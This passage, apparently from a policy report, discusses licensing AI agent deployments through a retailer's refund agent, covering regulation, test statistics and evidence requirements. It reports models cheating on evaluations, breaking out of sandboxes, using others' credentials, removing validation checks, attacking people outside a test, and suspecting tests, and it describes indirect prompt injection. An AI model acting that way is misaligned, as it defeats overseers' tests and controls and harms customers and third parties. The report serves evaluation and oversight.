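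American states have concentrated on the companies that develop the most powerful models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a large developer must publish how it manages catastrophic risks, make no materially false statements about them, and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It does not need the state's permission to release a model, and the law gives the state no power to stop the release.

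Disclosure lets outsiders hold a developer to what it has published, but it helps the retailer very little. A developer's plan for preventing its model from helping to make a biological weapon is not evidence that an agent built on that model will pay the right refund.

### Licensing a model and licensing a deployment

A model licence lets a developer release a model, while a deployment licence lets an organisation use an agent built on that model for particular work. Reviewers of a model release have to consider the worst that anyone could do with the model, such as finding weaknesses in other people's software. Reviewers of an agent that would pay refunds have to consider the mistakes it could make in that one job. A widely available model can still be dangerous in a deployment, as PocketOS found, and a model that worries a government may be safe for answering customer complaints.

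In June 2026 the US government withdrew models that companies were already using. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June asking developers to give the government voluntary access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it was not intended to create a mandatory licence. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.

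According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and barred access by any foreign national, including the company's foreign employees. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply (Atlantic Council, *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

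The government acted after reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to do cybersecurity work it should have refused. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor, known software flaws that other companies' models could also find. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders supported that view in an open letter. A White House official told reporters anonymously that the order was a last resort after hours of "begging them" to cooperate. The government disclosed no specific threat, so outsiders cannot tell who was right.

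Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. The Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for future models and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The department kept the right to reimpose the controls, and Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations.

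If the retailer's refund agent had run on Fable 5, its internal licence would have stayed in force after 12 June, with the same signatures and payment limits, but the system it covered would have stopped working. Over 19 days, about 4,560 small refund requests would have gone to staff. Anthropic's other models still worked, so an engineer could have switched the agent to one of them in an afternoon. That would have put an untested system in charge of refunds, but the owners might well have allowed it as the queue grew by 240 requests a day.

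When Fable 5 returned, the retailer should have rerun its tests before reconnecting the agent to the payment system. Anthropic had strengthened the model's safeguards before restoring it, so it might not have behaved like the one the retailer tested, even though the name was the same. The retailer would also have had to consider who was using the agent. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways of checking users' nationality, which few companies would have thought of as part of an agent's operating envelope.

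OpenAI soon became the second company affected. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and it reportedly got the government's go-ahead for a general release on 8 July. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to a licensing regime, whatever the executive order says, because developers now know what may follow if they refuse a "voluntary" request. He warns that a president could use such secret powers to favour a political ally or a company in which his family had invested.

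The government reportedly finished its framework in August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what remained unknown in October, including which models the framework covers and who may see it. By De Mooy's test, this is discretion rather than a process. California's DMV, by contrast, publishes its criteria and must hold a hearing within 21 days if a suspended company asks for one.

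Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it does so through a fair and transparent procedure set by statute. The Atlantic Council article proposes public criteria, advance notice, a written finding of harm, and a rule that emergency orders expire after 30 days unless the government produces new evidence. The expiry rule would not have shortened a 19-day shutdown. Notice would have done the most to help companies using the model, since even a week would have let the retailer test and license a replacement.

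Two proposals in Congress would give model approval a legal basis, though neither is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime, in which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the testing. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

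A third bill, the FRONTIER Act, would place the main duties on developers. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the version introduced in July put the lightest requirements on companies that only use other firms' AI tools. A bank would still have to decide for itself whether an approved model may grant payment breaks. If the government later withdrew that approval, every agent the bank had built on the model would stop the same day.

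## What evidence a licence should require

Whoever issues a licence has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. The kitchenware retailer's refund agent, for example, handles about 240 small requests a day without approval, or 7,200 in a 30-day month, so an error rate that sounds tiny can still affect many customers.

### Running each test more than once

An AI agent can decide the same complaint correctly one day and wrongly the next. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) explain in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that a language model chooses each step as it goes, so the same agent may take a different path each time it does the same task. A tester who runs each case once will miss this variation. If the agent decides a complaint correctly in six runs out of ten, a single run has a 60% chance of recording a pass.

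If an agent succeeds on 95% of attempts, the chance that it succeeds eight times in a row is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. A retailer that ran every test case eight times should therefore expect at least one failure in about a third of them.

This assumes that the 5% failure rate applies equally to every case. The agent might instead get the same 95% of cases right every time and always fail the rest, perhaps because they involve handwritten receipts. Running each case once would give a score of about 95% either way, but repeated runs would show the difference. The retailer can send handwritten receipts to staff, but if any case could fail, it can only lower the agent's limit or check more of its work.

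### What a clean record proves

Suppose testers check an agent for one serious mistake, refunding the wrong customer's order, and see none in *n* trials. If the agent makes this mistake with probability *p* in each trial, its chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*, meaning that an agent with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing the trials without this mistake.

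| Trials without a mistake | Upper bound on the failure rate | Expected mistakes a month at that rate | Monthly cost at $20 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 216 | $4,320 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 43 | About $860 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 7 | About $140 |

The table shows the highest rates that the trials cannot reasonably rule out, and the true rates may be far lower. Similarly, even a perfect record over Nolla's first 100 patients in Utah would not rule out a 3% error rate, and a perfect record over 500 patients would not rule out a rate of 0.6%.

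One mistake raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. With one mistake in 500 trials, the retailer could still face about 68 mistakes a month. If the engineers fix the fault, they need new cases for the retest. A clean rerun of the same 500 cases doesn't count as 500 clean trials, because they have adjusted the agent to pass those cases.

The arithmetic is also reliable only if the trials are independent, resemble the live work and all use one version of the agent, and these conditions often aren't met. Running 30 complaints 100 times each produces 3,000 trials, but if the agent's mistakes depend mostly on the complaint, the bound is closer to 3/30, or 10%, than to 0.1%. Past complaints may also differ from future ones. Customers may send in more doubtful claims once they learn that an agent answers in minutes, and complaints from last spring won't include a Christmas rush.

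The retailer can work backwards from the loss it will accept. If it can tolerate $1,000 a month in mistaken refunds, that is 50 mistakes at $20 each, or about 0.7% of requests. To show that the agent meets this limit, it needs about 430 trials without a mistake, or about 680 if it allows one. It should set a separate limit for wrong refusals, because most of that loss falls on customers. If that limit is also 50 a month, an agent that wrongly refuses 2% of requests would fail, since it would turn away 144 customers with valid claims each month.

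Much of the work in a trial is deciding the right answer for each case. At four minutes a complaint, 3,000 complaints would take one employee 200 hours, or five working weeks. That is a lot of work to prevent a few $20 mistakes, but very little if the agent could delete the customer database.

### How a good score can mislead

Vendors often quote results on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a review of 24 sources, cites research in which small choices in a benchmark's design overstated or understated agents' performance by up to 100%. An agent that really completes 40% of tasks could therefore score 80%. A benchmark may help the retailer decide which agents to try, but the retailer still has to test them on its own complaints.

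The tests also have to involve real tools. Koch and Wellbrock cite evidence that a model that refuses a request in conversation will not reliably refuse to carry it out with a tool. To find out whether an agent would refund a stolen order, testers should therefore give it a payment tool in a sandbox and see what it does, rather than ask it in a chat window.

An agent can also reach the right result in the wrong way. For example, an agent might pay the correct customer $32 but open four other customers' records first. A test that checks only the payment would pass the agent. Hossain and colleagues' example of the auditor's invoices also showed how permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result. Testers should therefore score the steps as well as the outcome.

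Some agents pass tests by cheating. *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran five leading models 475 times each. All five cheated, for example by looking up answers online or getting round network restrictions. In one test that a setup error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service and tried to reach AISI's own evaluation systems.

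If a retailer scores a refund agent on how many complaints it closes, the agent could cheat by closing them without settling them. Testers should keep the test answers where the agent can't access them, and inspect some of the passes as well as the failures.

The tests should also include cases in which the right action is to stop. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) proposes testing how agents behave when authority is missing, records conflict or information is out of date. The retailer could show its agent a courier record that says "delivered" alongside a photograph of an empty box, or switch off the order database halfway through a case. The paper has no data on whether organisations that run such tests have fewer accidents, but the tests cost little to try.

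### Testing against attackers

A refund agent reads text from strangers. A customer can hide a claim in an email that a manager has approved the refund, and the model may follow it as an instruction. Security engineers call this indirect prompt injection.

Models differ widely in how well they resist attacks. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, published results on 1 December 2026 from tests of 15 different attacks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that the attacks compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати* gives a rate of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model. According to Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë*, these rates apply only to the scenarios that Gray Swan tested. Even so, the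 gap is wide enough that the evidence for a licence should include which model the agent uses.

Suppose the retailer chooses a resistant model, and its testers try 100 planted instructions without success. The 3/*n* rule would suggest a failure rate below 3%, but the rule doesn't work against an attacker because it assumes that future attempts will resemble the trials. A fraudster will look for attempts that don't, and can change the wording after each refusal and share whatever works.

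If each attempt is independent, a fraudster who just repeats an attack that works 2.3% of the time has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 tries and a 90% chance in 100. Once the fraudster finds a wording that works reliably, the next request could have a close to 100% chance of success.

An attack test shows only whether certain people, with a certain amount of time and access, succeeded, so the licence file should record those details. "Two outside testers spent 40 hours, had a copy of the agent's instructions and obtained four refunds" is much more useful than "passed adversarial testing".

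OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents that test a model by changing a task, watching how the model responds and adapting their next attempt. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. These findings show that such failures are possible, but not how often they would happen in ordinary work.

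The retailer can get firmer evidence by assuming that an attacker has hijacked the agent. Its engineers can replace the model with a script that tries to break each payment limit by every route. A fixed rule gives the same result every time, so one attempt per limit and route is usually enough. If the payment system rejects every attempt, a hijacked agent cannot pay out more than the daily cap on its own, however good the attack is.

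The payment limits do not stop a hijacked agent from revealing a customer's address or promising a refund that the retailer never intended. To guard against those failures, the retailer still depends on the model, on limits to the records the agent can read and on continued attack testing.

### When the model suspects a test

Advanced models increasingly notice when they are being tested. In 96% of runs in one AISI pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2, a restricted-access Anthropic model, considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's own audits judged test awareness to have shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the awareness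 made the model behave better or worse.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared results from a test at OpenAI of whether agents respect warnings with behaviour in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). This is the opposite of the obvious worry, that a model behaves well in the test and badly afterwards.

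The model's performance seems to have depended on what it thought the test was for. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling the agent only that it was under evaluation did not significantly change the results, but telling it the test's purpose moved its score substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. Infobae reports that attempts succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model correctly guessed that the test concerned warnings, compared with 22.8% when it guessed that the test was about resisting planted instructions. In the latter case, it may have mistaken the genuine warning for an attack.

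The study covers one company's models, and its tests only approximately matched real cases. But it shows that the retailer can't correct for test awareness by subtracting a few points from the score, because the score can be too high or too low. The tests are still useful for choosing between agents, since OpenAI found that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use.

Bad behaviour in a test deserves more weight than good behaviour. In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside an AISI cybersecurity test by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the scenario in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking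 would harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. If the refund agent pays a fraudster in the sandbox, the vendor should not be able to dismiss the failure by pointing out that the agent had recognised it was in a sandbox.

### Evidence from live work

The retailer can start in shadow mode, where the agent works on real complaints but staff still make the payments. This is better than a sandbox of made-up customers because real complaints give the agent fewer hints that it is being tested, but it doesn't remove the problem. OpenAI warns that even replayed conversations can look artificial if the simulated tool replies contain inconsistencies.

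The next stage is a supervised launch, in which the agent pays refunds to real customers and an employee checks each refund during the one-hour hold, while they can still stop a mistake. At 240 requests a day, the retailer would have 3,000 cases in less than two weeks. At four minutes a check, the work would take 16 hours a day, or two full-time employees.

Live evidence accumulates slowly for rare failures. A mistake that happens once in 10,000 requests would appear about every six weeks, and the retailer might not notice it. OpenAI points out that monitors miss some misbehaviour and that safeguards hide what a model would have done without them. To partly address the second problem, the payment system should record any attempt it rejects, such as an $80 refund, and somebody should find out why the agent made it. AIUC's reply to the Financial Stability Board suggests recording which control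 prevented or limited the loss. Ten blocked payments in a week are a good reason not to raise the limit, even if they cost nothing.

A vendor may offer live evidence from its other customers. A million refunds at a clothing retailer, where most complaints concern size, would show that the product can run at scale, but would be little evidence of how it would handle complaints about cracked kettles for the kitchenware retailer.

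### New versions and teams of agents

A new version can change an agent's behaviour drastically. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's results on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A model could solve most of the scenarios only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used credentials or files outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

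These percentages don't predict behaviour in ordinary work, because Anthropic designed the scenarios to tempt the models. Mythos 5.2's outputs also showed more suspicion of being tested than those of other recent Claude models except the related Fable 5.2, and Anthropic says this makes real behaviour harder to predict. But on the same test, one version broke out about 12 times as often as another released only months later. An update could also make an agent worse, and the retailer would find out only by testing again.

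A licence that names one model may cover work that another model sometimes does. When safeguards on Claude Fable 5.2 block a cybersecurity request, Anthropic answers with an older model, Opus 4.8, and when they block a biology request, it uses Opus 5. Refund requests should rarely trigger this, but requests to an agent that helps the retailer's IT staff might. The buyer therefore has to ask the supplier which models can answer and when.

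Agents can also behave worse in teams than alone, according to findings published in November 2026 by Sumer Vaid and, separately, by Srinivasan and colleagues. Even without that effect, if three agents each get their part of a case right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three succeed together only about 86% of the time.

Agents can also cause harm together while each stays within its licence, as the voucher and refund agents could. EthicAI's *Response to Consultation*, a reply to the Financial Stability Board from a British firm that assesses AI systems, recommends studying how one wrong action could spread through connected systems before anyone contains it. At the retailer, a courier's agent might wrongly mark 300 parcels as lost. The refund agent would apply the policy correctly and pay 300 customers an average of $20 each, reaching its $6,000 cap in one day. The retailer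 should therefore test the refund agent with false information from the agents it works with, including a message from the front-desk agent that wrongly claims a supervisor's approval.

### Logs and stated reasoning

Many models produce a written account of their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. The FSB's draft suggested logging it for some systems, and AIUC objected. It pointed out that the draft's own annex conceded that the displayed reasoning may not match the steps the model actually used. AIUC would rely instead on records that somebody can check:

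- what the agent received, and what information it looked up
- every request it made to a tool, and the result
- the identity and permissions it used
- which rules allowed or blocked each action
- who approved, overrode or made an exception
- what happened as a result

AISI's cheating tests support AIUC. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, the models identified their own wrongdoing and called it wrong less than half the time. Some had written almost no reasoning for the step that AISI flagged. Others had worked out whether an action was cheating and then did it anyway.

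Discarding the reasoning would be a mistake, though. Hsu and Arnesen could work out why models failed the warnings test partly because the models' written reasoning included guesses about its purpose. AIUC itself accepts that summaries of a model's reasoning can be useful as unverified explanations. If the refund agent writes that a customer "seems to know the manager", a supervisor has a clue to follow up, which becomes evidence once the supervisor finds the planted sentence in the customer's email.

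Action logs show what the agent did, but they don't show that the payment system would have blocked a forbidden refund if the agent had tried one, so the engineers still need to run their script. Reading the logs is also getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The retailer can check the agent's log against records the agent cannot change, such as the bank's list of payments.

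### A minimum package of evidence

AIUC's reply to the FSB lists evidence a bank could collect before it approves an important AI system. AIUC sells certification and EthicAI sells assessments, so both gain if organisations demand more evidence. But an organisation could produce most of the items on AIUC's list itself, and they can be condensed into seven.

The amount of evidence should depend on how much harm an action can do and whether anyone can undo it. EthicAI suggests sorting an agent's actions by whether their effects are reversible, and Sure would ask for less evidence when the consequences are small. The table applies this to three invented agents at the retailer. One drafts replies that staff check and send, one is the refund agent, and one deletes customers' records on request.

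| Evidence | Drafts replies | Pays refunds up to $50 | Deletes customer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The configuration tested | Model, instructions and readable documents | The same, plus tools, payment key, limits and approval points | The same, plus database permissions and backups |
| Independent challenge | A colleague from another team reads 50 drafts | Someone outside customer service chooses the tests and tries to break the limits | Outside specialists attack it and adapt their methods |
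| Pass marks set before testing | Staff correct a fact in no more than one draft in 20 | Results consistent with at most 50 wrong payments and 50 wrong refusals a month | No wrong deletion in 3,000 varied trials |
| Open findings | A list that users can see | An owner, a deadline and a temporary restriction for each | No serious finding left open |
| Action log | Drafts and corrections | Every lookup, payment, rejection and approval | The same, stored where the agent cannot alter it |
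| Shutdown rehearsal | Staff switch it off once | Staff cut the payment key and work the queue twice a year | The same every quarter, plus restoring deleted records |
| Changes that reopen the decision | New documents, or permission to send | Any change on an agreed list | Any change to the agent or the database |

Testing alone is not enough for the deletion agent. If it handles ten requests a day, a clean record over 3,000 trials is still consistent with nearly four wrong deletions a year. The retailer would do better to make the action reversible, for example by hiding records for 30 days before erasing them. Railway took a similar approach when it extended its 48-hour delay to deletions through its API. With the delay in place, the retailer could reasonably ask for less evidence, because staff would have a month to notice a mistake.

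Pass marks need to be set before anyone sees the results. Suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses 1.4% of requests and the head of customer service wants to launch it on Monday. If nobody has written down a limit, 1.4% will probably seem acceptable, even though it means wrongly refusing about 100 customers a month. AIUC wants the people who challenge the deployment to examine the thresholds and the test plan as well as the results.

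They should also check which column the agent belongs in. EthicAI warns that a team has an incentive to rate its own system as low-risk to avoid oversight. For example, a "drafting" agent whose messages go out automatically after ten minutes belongs with the agents that act. A small firm may have nobody who is both independent and competent to make that judgement. AIUC recommends outside help in that case, but EthicAI says few people can do this work, so the firm may be wiser to keep the agent's authority narrow.

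Open findings need an expiry date, or a temporary exception can last for years. If the agent misreads dates in photographs of receipts, the owners could approve it on condition that staff handle all photographed receipts until the end of March. If the engineers haven't fixed the fault by then, the restriction stays and the owners review it. AIUC would record such a licence as conditionally approved, so a later reader could see that the agent had passed with a known fault.

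A shutdown rehearsal tests both the off switch and the staff who take over the agent's work. Suppose the duty manager cuts the agent's payment key. The team times how long payments take to stop and checks what happens to refunds still inside the one-hour hold. Staff then have to decide the 240 small requests that arrive each day, which takes 16 hours at four minutes each. If the retailer has kept only one person who can do this, working eight hours a day, the backlog will grow by 120 requests a day. EthicAI recommends such "AI-off" drills because people lose skills they no longer use, and because a supplier's failure could affect many companies at once.

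### Changes that reopen the decision

The ATO and the Forum's template both leave room for argument over which changes require re-authorisation. A written list of triggers avoids most of that argument. AIUC's list covers changes to the model, tools, permissions, instructions, data, monitoring and customers served, as well as incidents and near misses.

A full reassessment after every change would be slow and would tempt people to hide small changes. The organisation can retest only the affected parts, as AIUC recommends, if it can show that the rest is unaffected. At the retailer, this might look as follows.

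| Change | What the retailer retests |
|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | All task and attack tests, with the old and new versions on the same cases |
| An engineer rewrites the agent's instructions | Task and attack tests, with a quick check of the payment limits |
| The agent gains access to loyalty points | What it can now read and change, and attacks through that data |
| The solo limit rises from $50 to $100 | New cases between those amounts, and the daily cap |
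| The retailer starts selling in Canada | Complaints under Canadian law, in French, and in Canadian dollars |
| The retailer halves the number of supervisors | Whether the remaining ones still catch planted bad requests |
| A fraud, a near miss or a newly published attack | The control that failed or nearly failed, and others like it |

The licence depends on a person looking carefully at each refund above $50, and one supervisor with twice as many requests may not do that. This change in supervision is easy to overlook because the agent hasn't changed.

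To catch unannounced changes, the retailer can run the same 50 complaints through the agent every night and track its score. If accuracy falls from 98% to 90%, the expected number of failures rises from one to five, which somebody should notice within a night or two. A fall from 98% to 97% would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation for weeks, even though it would mean about 72 more errors a month. Nightly checks are therefore good for catching a replaced model but are a poor way to detect a slow decline.

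The work an agent does can change over time, as can the agent itself. EthicAI advises comparing what an agent does with the scope the organisation approved. Suppose the retailer reads a sample of conversations every quarter and finds that one in 12 concerns a warranty claim, which the licence requires the agent to pass to staff. The owners have to block those cases or test the agent on warranty claims and license it to handle them.

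While they decide, the licence could be restricted or suspended, two of the possible states AIUC lists. Under a restricted licence, the agent could recommend refunds and staff would pay them. This would give the retailer new evidence on the changed agent and limit the harm if the change had made it worse.
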